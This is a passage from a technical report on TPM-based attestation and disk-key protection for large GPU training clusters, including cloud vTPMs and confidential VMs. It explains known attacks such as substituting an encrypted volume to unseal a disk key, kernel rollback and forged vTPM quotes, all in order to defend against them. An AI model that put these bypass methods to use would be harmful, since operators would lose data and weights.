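- After a firmware update, 1% of nodes fail wrongly and stay idle for four hours.
- Staff spend 20 minutes on each failed node, at $100 an hour.

| Event | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every node restarts once | 32,000 GPUs × 0.25 hours = 8,000 GPU-hours | $76,160 |
| 1% of nodes fail wrongly | 320 GPUs × 4 hours = 1,280 GPU-hours | $12,186 |
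| Staff examine those 40 nodes | 40 × 20 minutes = 13.3 hours | $1,333 |
| Every node fails wrongly | 32,000 GPUs × 4 hours = 128,000 GPU-hours | $1,218,560 |

A firmware update requires a restart with or without attestation. Attestation causes extra restarts if a missing reference value leads staff to restart healthy nodes.

The 1% failure would cost about $3,500 on older H100 GPUs, which rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). It would cost about $18,000 on B300s at the $14.04 an hour listed in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. An operator that owns its GPUs and has spare capacity loses less than these estimates.

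Staff also have to maintain the reference values. If five hardware models each get six firmware updates a year, and each update takes three hours, that is 90 hours of work. A new node image every two weeks, at two hours each, adds 52 hours. At $100 an hour, the 142 hours would cost $14,200 a year, slightly more than one incident in which 1% of nodes fail. Building the verifier software and its first set of rules takes longer, but a few months of an engineer's time would still cost less than one four-hour failure of the whole cluster.

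### One rejected node in a large job

A rejected B200 node that nobody needs costs about $76 an hour. If a training job on 512 nodes can't start without it, 4,096 GPUs wait, which costs about $39,000 an hour. The larger the job, the lower the rate of false failures has to be. If failures are independent, these are the chances that every healthy node passes:

| False failures per check | Job on 512 nodes | Job on all 4,000 nodes |
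|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 60% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 67% |

The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about machine-learning supercomputers, which need nearly every component to work. It also warns that if an operator scraps machines that fail attestation, one false signal can lead to the loss of hardware worth millions.

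Spare nodes solve much of this problem. At a 1% failure rate, a 512-node job would lose about five nodes on average, and a dozen spares would almost always be enough. But after a bad firmware update, nodes of the same model fail together, and no reasonable number of spares will help. A spare in another rack may also be a poor substitute if the job relies on fast links between GPUs in one rack.

Attesting nodes when they restart, before they are assigned to a job, lets the scheduler choose from nodes that have passed recently. If a node fails attestation, no job is delayed.

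A node may also pass before a job and fail a repeat check during it. The firmware's measurements normally stay the same until a restart, so the most likely causes are a changed policy or a fault in the attestation software. If the operator has just changed the policy, it makes sense to let the job save a checkpoint before replacing the node. If the TPM's reset count has changed without a recorded restart, the operator should remove the node at once, even though this interrupts the job.

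### From observing to enforcing

An operator that turns on enforcement on the first day is likely to reject much of the cluster. NICo fails every machine on a new site until someone has configured approvals. A gradual rollout avoids this:

1. **Observe.** Collect quotes and logs from every node without acting on them. Continue until each node has restarted several times and each model has had a firmware update. This shows which PCRs are stable and which TPMs lack a usable certificate. NVIDIA recommends using past reports in this way to choose which PCRs to check.
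2. **Alert.** Write the policy, and notify staff whenever a node would have failed. Fix the causes until false failures are rare enough for the largest job. From the table above, a cluster that runs 512-node jobs might aim for one false failure in 10,000 checks.
3. **Enforce.** Withhold credentials from nodes that fail. Start with idle nodes of one model, and add the others over several weeks.

The first two stages provide little protection, because a compromised node still receives its secrets. The Trusted Computing Group notes that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs results that nobody checks. An operator that sets an enforcement date at the start is less likely to stay at the alert stage indefinitely.

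Permissive mode in NICo turns every report into a bundle, including any from an altered node. When the observing stage ends, the administrator should delete these bundles and create new ones from reviewed reports.

### Canary nodes and automatic halts

After enforcement begins, every update can cause false failures. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments by Ruffin and others in which unexpected operating system updates made Keylime reject healthy machines. As with dbx updates, adding the new reference values beforehand prevents most such failures. Operators should keep the old values on the list until the last node has restarted, then remove them so that a node can't return to the old version and still pass.

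Canary nodes are the few nodes that receive an update first. They should include every combination of server model and network card, since a fault often affects only one combination. They are good at revealing faults that affect a whole model, but not rare ones. If an update makes 1% of nodes fail at random, a group of 40 canaries has only a 33% chance of including at least one failure, while a group of 400 has a 98% chance.

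The system therefore has to keep counting failures after the canary stage. When attestation failures rise, Google automatically stops the rollout and alerts its engineers, who roll the update back or send out a fixed version. A smaller operator could use a simple rule, such as stopping after any unexplained failure among the canaries, or after more than 0.5% of nodes fail in a later group. With 4,000 nodes, stopping at the 10% stage limits the failure to 400 nodes even if every updated node fails, which would cost about $122,000 over four hours instead of $1.2 million.

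### Handling a node that fails

The node should receive no new jobs or credentials, and the operator should revoke those it already has. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime could revoke a server's network and disk encryption keys, which cut it off from the other servers. After that, the response depends on what failed:

| What the verifier finds | Likely causes | Response |
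|---|---|---|
| The same new digest on many nodes after an update | Missing reference value | Stop the rollout, compare the digest with the build system's or vendor's value, then approve it |
| A digest that no other node has | Incomplete update, or tampering | Isolate the node and save its evidence before reimaging |
| A log that doesn't reproduce the PCR values | Missing log file, or an edited log | Request the logs again, and isolate the node if the mismatch remains |
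| An unknown EK | Replaced motherboard, or another machine | Look for a repair record |
| No answer | Network fault, or crashed agent | Restart the agent, and issue no credentials until the node passes |

If the unexplained digest is in PCR 0 or 2, reimaging won't help. The operator has to reinstall the server's or card's firmware, ideally with a tool that doesn't run on the suspect system. A node that fails again needs a hardware inspection.

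When nodes fail attestation after an update, staff should approve a particular digest rather than a list of nodes, so that a node with a different digest continues to fail. Forty idle B200 nodes cost about $3,000 an hour, so staff may be tempted to approve every node that failed. Thirty-nine of them may well have the same harmless new digest, but a bulk approval would also let through a fortieth that an attacker had altered.

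### When the verifier is unavailable

If nodes need a fresh credential every hour, an outage of the verifier can stop the whole cluster within an hour. At B200 prices, each further hour of downtime costs about $305,000. Accepting nodes without a check during an outage would keep the cluster running, but an attacker could then get a compromised node accepted by disabling the verifier.

During an outage, it is safer to let nodes that have already passed attestation continue for a limited time and to admit no new ones. If credentials last eight hours and nodes renew them every two, a node always has at least six hours left when an outage begins. However, an intruder can use a stolen session for up to eight hours, so the services that accept the credentials also need a revocation list that staff can update quickly.

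Operators can also make outages less likely. Google's scheduler doesn't depend on outside services during a check, and Azure has a separate attestation service in each cluster, which should keep a local fault from affecting other clusters. For 4,000 nodes, two or three verifiers, each with its own copy of the reference values, would probably be enough.

A power failure is harder to handle because every node restarts at once. The verifiers have to start first, so they can't keep their reference values on storage that only attested nodes can open. Nodes that retry every minute, as NICo's do, would together send about 67 requests a second, roughly the limit of the 50-worker verifier described above. A random delay before each node's first attempt would spread the load.

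The operator also needs an emergency override for cases where the verifier is wrong. The override should require approval from two people, apply only to named nodes, and expire within hours. An override that doesn't expire can leave a node outside attestation long after people have forgotten why it was exempted.

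## Releasing storage keys only to a node that booted correctly

A credential issued after attestation protects data that the node fetches from elsewhere, but checkpoints and training data cached on the node's own disks need encryption. Anyone who removes an unencrypted disk can read it. Linux usually encrypts disks with LUKS, but nobody is at a GPU node's console to type a passphrase. The node has to obtain the disk key by itself, and only after it has booted correctly. An operator can seal the key in the node's TPM or keep it on a server that releases it after remote attestation.

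### Sealing a disk key

Sealing stores a secret so that the TPM releases it only when the PCRs satisfy a policy. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* (Poettering, 2022) describes how systemd does this:

1. **Create the key.** The node generates a random disk key and encrypts the disk with it.
2. **Attach a policy.** The node gives the TPM the disk key and a policy for the PCRs. The TPM encrypts the disk key with its storage root key, which never leaves the TPM.
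3. **Store the result.** The node writes the encrypted disk key to the disk's header. A thief gains nothing by copying it, because only this TPM can decrypt it.
4. **Unseal at boot.** The initial file system passes the encrypted disk key to the TPM. If the PCRs satisfy the policy, the TPM decrypts it and the kernel opens the disk.
5. **Close access.** As the boot leaves the initial file system, systemd extends PCR 11 with a fixed word. If the policy allows only the earlier value, the TPM won't release the disk key again until the next restart.

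Step 5 prevents an intruder who later gains root from unsealing the disk key, but the intruder can still read files on the unlocked disk. The TPM reset and bus attacks described earlier can also expose the key.

### How a kernel update locks the owner out

The simplest policy contains fixed PCR values. This example uses the toy rule from the earlier replay (multiply the old value by 7, add the digest, and keep the last three digits). The kernel's digest is 305 before an update and 618 after it. The other digests are 142, 260 and 731.

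| Measured into PCR 11 | Value with the old kernel | Value with the new kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 305 | 618 |
| Initial file system | 277 | 468 |
| "enter-initrd" | 199 | 536 |
| "leave-initrd" | 124 | 483 |

The operator sealed the disk key to a PCR 11 value of 199, which the register held while the initial file system was running. After the update, PCR 11 contains 536 at that point, so the TPM does not release the key, just as it would not if an intruder had replaced the kernel.

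The operator can avoid this by calculating 536 in advance and resealing the key before the restart. mjg59 (2017) warned that this can easily go wrong if several steps of an update affect the measurements. In a cluster, each TPM needs its own sealed copy, so one kernel update means resealing 4,000 keys, and a node that is off at the time misses the change. GRUB makes the calculation harder because it measures the path it takes through its configuration as well as the files it loads.

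### Signed policies and pcrlock

The TPM command PolicyAuthorize lets the owner seal a disk key to a public key instead of to PCR values. The TPM releases the disk key if it receives a valid signature for the current PCR values. Unmitigated Risk recommends this pattern for fleets because updates don't lock owners out of their data. It works like a signed baseline, except that the TPM does the checking.

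systemd puts the signature in the UKI. The build system calculates PCR 11 for the new image, signs the result and adds the signature in a section that the node doesn't measure. Every node that boots this UKI gets the same PCR 11 value, so one signature works for all 4,000 and nobody has to reseal anything. Poettering advises using a separate signing key for each series of images, since the Secure Boot key may cover a wider range of software.

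However, the signature for the old value, 199, remains valid. An attacker can save an old kernel with its signature, wait until someone finds a vulnerability in it, and put both back (Planas, 2026, *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption*). Poettering had proposed tying each signature to a range of values on a TPM counter that can only increase. For example, the signature for version 5.1 might be valid while the counter is between 100 and 120, and the signature for a version with an urgent fix while it is between 121 and 122. Booting the fixed version would raise the counter to 121 and permanently disable 5.1's signature. systemd had not implemented this in 2022, and Planas still treated rollback as a limitation of signed policies in March 2026.

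systemd's newer tool, pcrlock, keeps the policy in the TPM's permanent memory. It reads the node's event logs, predicts which PCR values the next boot could produce, and writes a policy that allows them. Before the update, the policy would allow both 199 and 536. Once the new kernel works, the operator removes 199, and the old kernel can no longer unseal the disk key. openSUSE already prefers pcrlock and is dropping its older tool for signed policies. TPMs designed before 2016 may lack the command that pcrlock needs, and systemd's manual for version 258.2 still calls the tool experimental.

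With pcrlock, each node updates its own policy. The TPM protects the policy with a PIN, but a correctly booted node can unseal that PIN, so an intruder with root on the node could probably authorise a malicious kernel. That intruder would not have access to a signing key kept on the build server.

| Policy | What the operator relies on | After a kernel update | An old, vulnerable kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
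| Fixed PCR values | The values chosen when sealing | Reseal on every node | Can still unseal a saved copy of the old sealed key |
| Signed policy | Whoever holds the signing key | Sign once for all nodes | Can still unseal |
| pcrlock | Root on each node, and the PIN | Update the policy on every node | Can't unseal once its values are removed |

The release notes for systemd 258 recommend pcrlock for PCR 7 combined with a signed policy for PCR 11. According to *systemd & TPM in 2025* (Poettering, 2025), TPMs don't really support combining the two in one policy, so systemd splits the disk key and protects each part separately. The combination doesn't prevent rollback by itself, because an old kernel can have a valid PCR 11 signature and leave PCR 7 unchanged. To prevent it, the operator also has to add the old image's hash to dbx. The firmware then refuses the image, and turning Secure Boot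 off or restoring the old dbx changes PCR 7.

### Which PCRs to bind to

Sealing the disk key to PCR 7 alone is a weak choice because PCR 7 records who signed the boot software, not which version ran. On a node with factory keys, someone who controls the boot server may be able to start an older kernel from the same vendor with a different initial file system. PCR 7 can stay the same, in which case the TPM releases the disk key to the attacker's programs. Poettering said in a social media reply that such a weak model was probably not worth using.

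Binding to PCR 7 became common because kernel updates usually don't change it. systemd bound to it by default until version 258, then stopped because Secure Boot lists now change at least as often as firmware. systemd now binds to no PCRs by default, so if an operator omits the PCR options, the TPM will release the disk key to any operating system started on that server. The example in Ubuntu's *TPM-based LUKS decryption with Clevis*, a guide to a widely used unlocking tool, also lists no PCRs. Such a binding protects a disk only if someone removes it from the server.

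PCR 11 alone is also weak because the UKI's own startup program writes the measurements, so an attacker's program could write the digests of a genuine UKI and reach the right value. Adding PCR 7 helps because the firmware records the Secure Boot policy there before either program starts. It helps most if db contains the operator's own certificate and not those of other Linux vendors.

On nodes that boot through GRUB, the disk key also needs to be bound to PCR 9, which covers the initial file system. Security Innovation demonstrated on Ubuntu 22.04 that when the key is bound only to PCRs 0, 2, 4, 7 and 8, an altered initial file system can print it.

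For most encrypted disks, systemd suggests PCRs 7 and 11, plus 14 if the node uses shim. It advises against PCRs 0 and 2, which change with firmware updates, and argues that the certificates in PCR 7 already cover the code measured into them. That argument is reasonable for option ROMs but not for the server's firmware, which Secure Boot doesn't check. An operator who omits PCR 0 is relying on Boot Guard or PSB to keep altered firmware out. PCRs 1 and 3 are poor choices because some machines record changing voltages and temperatures there.

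### The volume that nobody checked

In January 2025, oddlama's *Bypassing disk encryption on systems with automatic TPM2 unlock* described a flaw that let someone with physical access and some preparation access the data on an encrypted disk in about ten minutes. A stricter choice of PCRs didn't necessarily fix it. oddlama demonstrated the attack on Fedora with Clevis and on NixOS with systemd's tools.

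The initial file system located the encrypted volume by its identifier, which isn't secret, and didn't check that it had opened the right one. An attacker could substitute a volume with the same identifier and a password they knew. When the TPM's key failed to open it, the system asked for a password instead. The genuine kernel then ran programs from the attacker's volume, and because the PCRs still had their expected values, those programs could unseal the real disk's key. On a server, someone with BMC access might be able to attach such a volume remotely.

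Several remedies exist:

- **A PIN.** The TPM requires a PIN as well as the right PCRs. This suits laptops but not 4,000 unattended nodes.
- **A policy for one boot phase.** The operator signs PCR 11 only for the "enter-initrd" phase, so the TPM refuses requests from programs on the volume. pcrlock's default policies last until shutdown and don't provide this protection alone.
- **A measurement of the volume.** systemd can measure the volume's key into PCR 15, and the policy can require PCR 15 to be zero. Opening any volume then closes access. The setting is off by default and normally works only on nodes that boot a UKI.
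- **A check before continuing.** openSUSE compares PCR 15 with its expected value and halts if they differ. Planas (2025), in *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption*, notes that three disks could produce six values depending on the order in which they open, so openSUSE fixes the order.
- **A fixed volume key.** Since systemd 260, the option `fixate-volume-key=` makes a node reject a volume whose key has the wrong hash, according to ManKier's *crypttab*. The hash differs between nodes, so it can't go in a UKI that they all share.

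Requiring PCR 15 to be zero interferes with pcrlock, because the node can no longer unseal the PIN it needs for policy updates. It also means the TPM can unlock only the first disk, but the operator can store the keys for the other disks there.

Servers should also disable the password prompt with `headless=`. Pulse Security's *Mashing Enter to bypass full disk encryption* (2023) had already shown that an attacker could take control of the early boot on an Ubuntu 20.04 machine that used Clevis and unlock the disk. Disabling the prompt doesn't verify the volume, so the node still needs one of the other checks.

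The worked build is less exposed because its programs come from the root image, whose hash is in the signed UKI, rather than from the encrypted disk. But a substituted cache could still contain altered checkpoints, and some checkpoint formats can run code when a program loads them.

A node with the right disk key could still write secrets to the disk in plain text. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) found that LUKS accepted a header naming a "null" cipher, which leaves data unchanged. The node should therefore also check the cipher, wherever the disk key comes from.

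### A key server that requires attestation

The alternative is to keep disk keys off the node. *Attestation with Trustee* documents an open-source system with three main services: one releases keys, one judges evidence, and one manages reference values. A node gets its disk key like this:

1. The initial file system connects to the network and requests the disk key.
2. The node goes through remote attestation, with the attestation service as the verifier.
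3. The key server checks that this node may have this disk key, fetches it and encrypts it for the node. Intel describes a key server that gets the keys from a separate key management system, so it doesn't have to store them itself.
4. The node decrypts the disk key and opens the disk.

On the first boot, no key exists yet. In the design presented at the Linux conference All Systems Go! (2026), the node encrypts its disk with a new random key and stores that key on the server. It requests the same key at later boots.

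The same method can release the key to a shared model store. Sealing works poorly for shared storage because the operator would need a separate sealed copy of the key for each TPM and would have to replace every copy whenever the key changed.

Much of the current work is for confidential virtual machines. A Red Hat developer preview generates a separate disk key for each node and recalculates the expected PCRs at every cluster update. An entry in Red Hat's issue tracker about fetching disk keys during installation covers virtual machines first, with physical servers listed as a likely later addition. Operators of physical GPU nodes will therefore probably need to do some integration work.

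Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 can already unlock disks through Trustee. It also supports Tang, a simpler network key server that doesn't check how the node booted. Tang protects a disk that is removed from the building, but it will release the key to a node that booted a malicious kernel.

### Recovery keys, repairs and fleet lockouts

Every sealed disk with data worth keeping needs a second way to unlock it. systemd can create a recovery key, a long random passphrase that also opens the disk. The operator should store recovery keys outside the cluster, since a copy on a locked disk is useless. If the boot-time passphrase prompt is disabled, staff can enter the recovery key from a signed rescue image.

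After a motherboard replacement, the new TPM can't decrypt anything sealed by the old one. Once the repair record has been matched, a technician unlocks the disk with the recovery key, seals a disk key to the new TPM and erases the old TPM's entry with `--wipe-slot=tpm2`. If a key server holds the disk key, the operator enrols the new TPM with the server, which then releases the same key as before.

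A dbx or certificate update can lock a whole cluster out of its disks. Suppose a cluster has 4,000 disks whose keys all depend on a fixed PCR 7 value, and the nodes install a new dbx list while they are running. The disks stay accessible until the nodes restart. If a power failure restarts all the nodes a month later, every disk stays locked, and entering the recovery keys at three minutes each would take 200 hours.

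With pcrlock, the operator can run `unlock-secureboot-policy` and then `make-policy` before the update, which leaves PCR 7 out of the policy until the node has restarted. (systemd's manual names `unlock-firmware-config` for this, apparently by mistake.) The disks have weaker protection until then, so it is better to do this for one group of nodes at a time. With a key server, a missing reference value can also stop every node, but staff can add it in one place and let the nodes retry.

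### Which design suits a training cluster

| | Disk key sealed in the TPM | Key server with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Not needed | Needed at every start; an outage doesn't close disks already open |
| Revocation | Someone has to change the policy or erase the key on the node | Staff block the node on the server, which takes effect at its next start |
| Stolen disk | Unreadable | Unreadable |
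| Stolen server | Unlocks its disk if it boots normally, so the thief can attack the running system | Gets no key if it can't reach the server or staff have blocked it |
| Audit | No central record | The server can log each release with the node's measurements |

For stateless training nodes, a key server is the better choice for model weights and shared storage. These nodes already need the network to start, so depending on it for keys is a minor drawback. The operator can also revoke keys quickly and has a record of which node received which key.

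Their local caches often need neither design. If a node encrypts its cache with a new random key at each boot, as Garden Linux does by default, there is no old key to seal or recover, but the node must download the cache again. For 10 TB over a 100-gigabit link, that takes about 13 minutes, or $17 of B200 time per node at the rental price used earlier. If all 4,000 nodes restart together, they must download 40 PB, which would take 11 hours from storage that delivers 1 TB a second. An operator that can't accept this delay should keep the caches across reboots and store a separate disk key for each node on the key server.

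Sealing is more useful for the few machines that have to start before everything else, such as the key servers themselves.

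## Attesting rented cloud instances through a virtual TPM

A customer who trains on rented virtual machines (instances) usually has no access to the host's TPM. The cloud provider instead supplies a virtual TPM (vTPM), which is implemented in software. An instance can use the vTPM for measured boot, quotes and sealing in the usual way, but the customer has to trust whoever runs that software.

### Where the keys are and who certifies them

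According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a host) manages the vTPM, and Google controls both the vTPM and the instance's firmware. The vTPM's keys and PCRs are therefore data on Google's host.

The provider must also save some of this data between restarts. Azure keeps an instance's security data in a file tied to its system disk, according to Microsoft's *Trusted Launch FAQ*. On AWS, disk snapshots leave out the vTPM's state, according to *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*. An instance restored from a snapshot therefore can't unseal a disk key that the original instance sealed, so the customer needs a recovery key.

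For a vTPM, the provider vouches for the keys instead of a TPM maker:

- On Google Cloud, a customer can fetch an instance's public EK with `gcloud compute instances get-shielded-identity`. Google Cloud recommends using it to identify an instance before sending it sensitive data.
- On Azure, the AK has a certificate that leads back to Microsoft's own authority for virtual TPMs.
- On AWS, the hypervisor signs a document containing the PCR values.

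These keys identify a virtual machine, not a physical server. EVE-OS, an operating system for edge computers, links the two more strongly by having the host's physical TPM sign each vTPM's EK.

### Google, Azure and AWS compared

| | Google Shielded VM | Azure Trusted Launch | AWS NitroTPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | vTPM, monitoring and Secure Boot are separate options | On for eligible new instances | Linux customers must enable it in their own image |
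| What the service checks | PCRs 4 and 7 on Linux | The boot log against a trusted baseline | PCRs 4 and 12, or PCR 7 |
| Who checks | Google's integrity monitoring | Microsoft Defender for Cloud | AWS's key management service (KMS) |
| After a failure | A log entry, and an alert if the customer sets one | A medium-severity alert | KMS withholds the key |
| GPU instances | Needs UEFI firmware, so test the chosen type | NC, ND and NV families, except the ND A100 v4 series and the oldest NC and NV series | P5, P5e, P5en, P6-B200, P6-B300, P6e-GB200 and several G types |

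Google's and Microsoft's standard checks only raise alerts, and by then an altered instance may already have the weights. AWS's check can prevent this because KMS releases the key only if the measurements match. On the other two clouds, a customer can get the same protection by running its own verifier and key server.

Google's check also relies on trust on first use, because an instance's first boot sets the baseline, according to Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview*. On Linux, the comparison normally leaves out PCRs 8 and 9, so someone could change the initial file system of an instance that boots through GRUB without causing the check to fail.

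An Azure instance can lack a vTPM without anyone noticing. Petri's *Microsoft Makes Trusted Launch the Default for New Azure Gen2 Virtual Machines* reported that if the chosen size or image doesn't support Trusted Launch, Azure still creates the instance without it. Customers who deploy from templates also have to register once before the default applies.

GPU drivers cause another problem on Azure. Microsoft advises customers to turn off Secure Boot when installing NVIDIA's CUDA driver on any Linux distribution except Ubuntu, but Azure's attestation fails whenever Secure Boot is off. Customers can use Ubuntu, which needs some extra installation steps, or test whether Red Hat's signed NVIDIA modules work with Secure Boot on.

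### What a vTPM quote proves

| What the customer wants to know | If the hypervisor is honest | If it is dishonest or compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Did this instance boot the expected bootloader and kernel? | Proved, if the verifier checks the right PCRs and the instance's key | Not proved |
| Was Secure Boot on, with the expected keys? | Proved | Not proved |
| Is the instance's firmware unaltered? | The provider's word | Not proved |
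| Can anyone on the host read the weights? | Not proved | Not proved |

If the hypervisor is honest, a quote is good evidence that no attacker has altered the customer's image or broken into the instance and installed a bootkit. It is still weak evidence about the firmware. Google measures a version label, such as "GCE Virtual Firmware v2", into PCR 0 instead of the firmware's code. All ordinary instances with that version have a PCR 0 value beginning `d0c70a93`, and altered firmware with the same label would produce the same value. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that AWS keeps PCRs 0 and 1 constant so that it can update its early boot code safely.

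Whoever controls the hypervisor can bypass the extend rule by writing the expected PCR values directly into the vTPM, or can copy the AK and sign a false quote elsewhere. The quote then proves only that someone with access to the key signed it. An intruder who controls one host's hypervisor can do this to every ordinary instance on that host, even if the provider is honest.

### Confidential virtual machines

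In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the instance's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it. AMD's versions are SEV and the newer SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. SEV-SNP and TDX also produce a report about the instance, signed with a key that the processor maker certifies. How much of the boot this report covers depends on the cloud:

| | Evidence about the firmware | Evidence about the bootloader and kernel |
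|---|---|---|
| SEV on Google | Google's vTPM | Google's vTPM |
| SEV-SNP on Google | Processor | Google's vTPM |
| TDX on Google | Processor | Processor |
| SEV-SNP or TDX on Azure | Processor | A vTPM inside the protected instance |

With SEV-SNP on Google Cloud, a malicious hypervisor could still forge the kernel measurements. TDX avoids this by keeping these measurements in its own registers, which work like PCRs, so the verifier doesn't need the vTPM.

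Azure moves the vTPM into the instance's encrypted memory. It runs in the paravisor, a small layer of Microsoft software below the customer's operating system. Microsoft describes how the evidence fits together, and a verifier can check it in this order:

1. Check the processor's signature on the hardware report, using AMD's or Intel's certificates.
2. Check the report's measurements of the firmware and paravisor.
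3. Hash the accompanying data, which includes the vTPM's public AK, and compare the result with the hash in the report.
4. Use that AK to check the quote, then replay the event log.

Step 3 prevents the hypervisor from substituting its own vTPM, because the hash of that vTPM's key wouldn't match the hash in the report.

The customer still has to trust the provider's code. Google signs a statement of the expected firmware hash, which lets a customer confirm that an instance runs Google's firmware but not that the firmware is free of flaws. Edgeless Systems' *Hardware attestation*, the documentation for an AI service on Azure, lists PCRs 0 to 3 as values that users can't reproduce, because Azure's firmware is closed source. This is still an improvement on an ordinary instance, because an intruder on the host can't silently replace the measured code.

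### Adding evidence from the GPU

NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, such as the H100 and B200, sign a report on their own firmware. The driver in the instance sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU, so the host can't read what passes between them. A GPU's report doesn't establish which software is using the GPU, so Intel (2026) recommends combining it with the processor's evidence:

1. A program in the instance collects a TDX quote and a report from each GPU, for up to eight GPUs.
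2. Intel's attestation service checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's service, which compares them with its reference values.
3. Intel returns one signed token with the results for the processor and each GPU.
4. The customer's key server checks the token before releasing the key to the weights.

The token may not prove that the GPUs are attached to that instance. Intel's service collects the two kinds of evidence independently and allows the GPU to be in a remote server. The customer relies on the software in the instance to report the GPUs it is using, so the key server should check that software's measurements as well as the overall GPU result.

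If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, which could delay a job. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

Few rented instances support all of this. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists two instance types, each with a single GPU, and neither can form a multi-node cluster. One pairs an H100 with TDX. The other pairs an RTX PRO 6000 with plain SEV, so the evidence about the instance comes only from Google's vTPM.

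Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment* describes how to attest the eight GPUs of a larger instance and the four switches that connect them. On that instance, `nvidia-smi conf-compute -f` normally reports confidential computing as off even when the protection is working. The right check is `nvidia-smi conf-compute -mgm`, which should show "Protected PCIe".

### When the processor has a flaw

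In February 2025 AMD disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how its processors check signatures on microcode updates. Someone with administrator rights on a host could load malicious microcode and then read or alter a SEV-SNP instance, even though SEV-SNP is meant to protect against such an attacker. Google researchers found the flaw, which Unmitigated Risk attributes to an insecure hash function. It affected EPYC server processors from the 7001 series to the 9005 series.

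An unpatched processor is still a genuine AMD processor, so its reports have valid signatures. A verifier that checks only the signature would accept a host on which an attacker could exploit the flaw.

AMD sent most of the server fixes to manufacturers in December 2024. Some processors also needed new SEV firmware so that an instance could confirm the fix through its attestation report. For these, the customer's verifier should require the report to show an SNP version of at least `0x18` for the EPYC 7003 series and `0x17` for the 9004 series. The same rule works for later flaws, but only after someone has discovered and fixed them.

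### Renting a whole server

Bare-metal rental gives the customer a physical server without the provider's hypervisor. The customer can't use a vTPM there, and AWS excluded bare-metal instances when it launched NitroTPM. If the provider gives access to the physical TPM, the tenant can:

- check the EK certificate, and compare the EK with the provider's inventory or the server maker's platform certificate;
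- request a quote and replay the event log;
- read PK, KEK, db and dbx, and replace them if the contract allows;
- compare the firmware measurements of several rented servers of the same model.

If the last check shows a difference between servers, the cause may be a harmless difference in firmware version, but the provider should be able to explain it. None of these checks covers the BMC, which the provider normally controls. Eclypsium made a test change to the BMC of a rented server, and the change remained after the server was returned.

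Between tenants, the provider should therefore reinstall or verify the BMC, UEFI, GPU and network card firmware, preferably without relying on the host's operating system. It should also restore the Secure Boot keys and current dbx, clear the TPM, erase the disks and reset the BMC's accounts. An attestation check like NICo's can then confirm the UEFI part of this work.

### A procedure for a customer

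1. **Enable the features explicitly.** Turn on the vTPM and Secure Boot in the deployment template, then confirm both from inside a test instance. Neither Azure nor AWS charges extra for its vTPM.

2. **Build an image that is easy to measure.** A signed UKI containing the root image's hash works here too. AWS's attestable images use a similar method, in which the boot file contains hashes of what it may load, so PCR 4 identifies all the code.

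3. **Record a baseline.** Calculate the image's measurements in the build system where possible. Take the provider's values from several new instances and leave out any that differ between them, such as Azure's PCR 6, which contains an instance identifier. On AWS, include PCR 12, which covers the command line passed to the boot file. According to Miggo, the tool `nitro-tpm-pcr-compute` omitted it before version 1.1.0. A policy based only on PCR 4 could then release a key to the right image started with an altered command line.

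4. **Verify before sending weights.** Get the instance's identity from the provider's interface, not from the instance. Keep the weights encrypted, and release the key only after a fresh quote passes. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes how KMS does this. The instance puts a public key in its signed document, and KMS encrypts its response to that key, so someone who copies the document can't read the response. A policy based on PCR 7 alone has the same weakness with old images as a disk key sealed to PCR 7.

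5. **Check the hardware evidence on confidential instances.** Require a minimum firmware version, and a passing result for every GPU. If attestation fails on Google with a mismatch at measurement 9, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* advises fully stopping and starting the instance, because a reboot from inside doesn't clear this known fault.

6. **Ask the provider for evidence about the host.** On ordinary instances, this is the only evidence the customer can get about the hypervisor. The request should name particular items:
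   - the results of the provider's own host attestation, and what it does with a host that fails;
   - the host's microcode and firmware versions, including the date it received the fix for CVE-2024-56161 if it has an affected AMD processor;
   - who can log in to the host or install a new hypervisor, and whether one person can do so alone;
   - an outside security assessment of the exact service. NCC Group (2025), for example, assessed Google's Confidential Space, but that is a different service from an ordinary GPU instance;
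   - for bare metal, a record of the firmware checks since the last tenant left.

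## Covering what boot attestation cannot show about a running node

A quote from a physical or virtual TPM covers only what software has measured since the last reset. A training node may run for weeks after that reset, and its boot PCRs normally stay the same the whole time.

### Day ten of a training run

Suppose gpu-0417 starts a 60-day job, and the operator's verifier requests a new quote every hour before renewing the node's credentials.

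| Day | What happens on the node | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The node boots the approved UKI and starts the job | A valid quote |
| 3 | An intruder exploits a kernel flaw and takes control without restarting the node | A valid quote with the same PCR values |
| 3 to 10 | The intruder reads storage keys from memory | The same |
| 10 | The intruder is still there | A fresh, correctly signed quote with the PCR values from day 0 |

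The day-ten quote is genuine. The random number proves that the TPM signed it that day, and the event log replays correctly. But the verifier checks the kernel only as it was at boot, and the storage service relies on its current state. So the verifier has renewed the intruder's access 168 times in the week since the break-in.

Quoting the same PCRs more often wouldn't help. Peters and Almasi described IBM Cloud's attestation as continuous, but it covered only UEFI and operating system components measured at boot. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) calls such evidence "untimely" because it misses attacks on a system that runs for a long time between restarts.

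### What the boot PCRs leave out

| Missing from the boot PCRs | Reason | Example on a GPU node |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in memory | Boot software hashes a program before it starts | A kernel that an exploit has altered |
| Files opened later | The boot measurements have already ended | A job's container or Python script |
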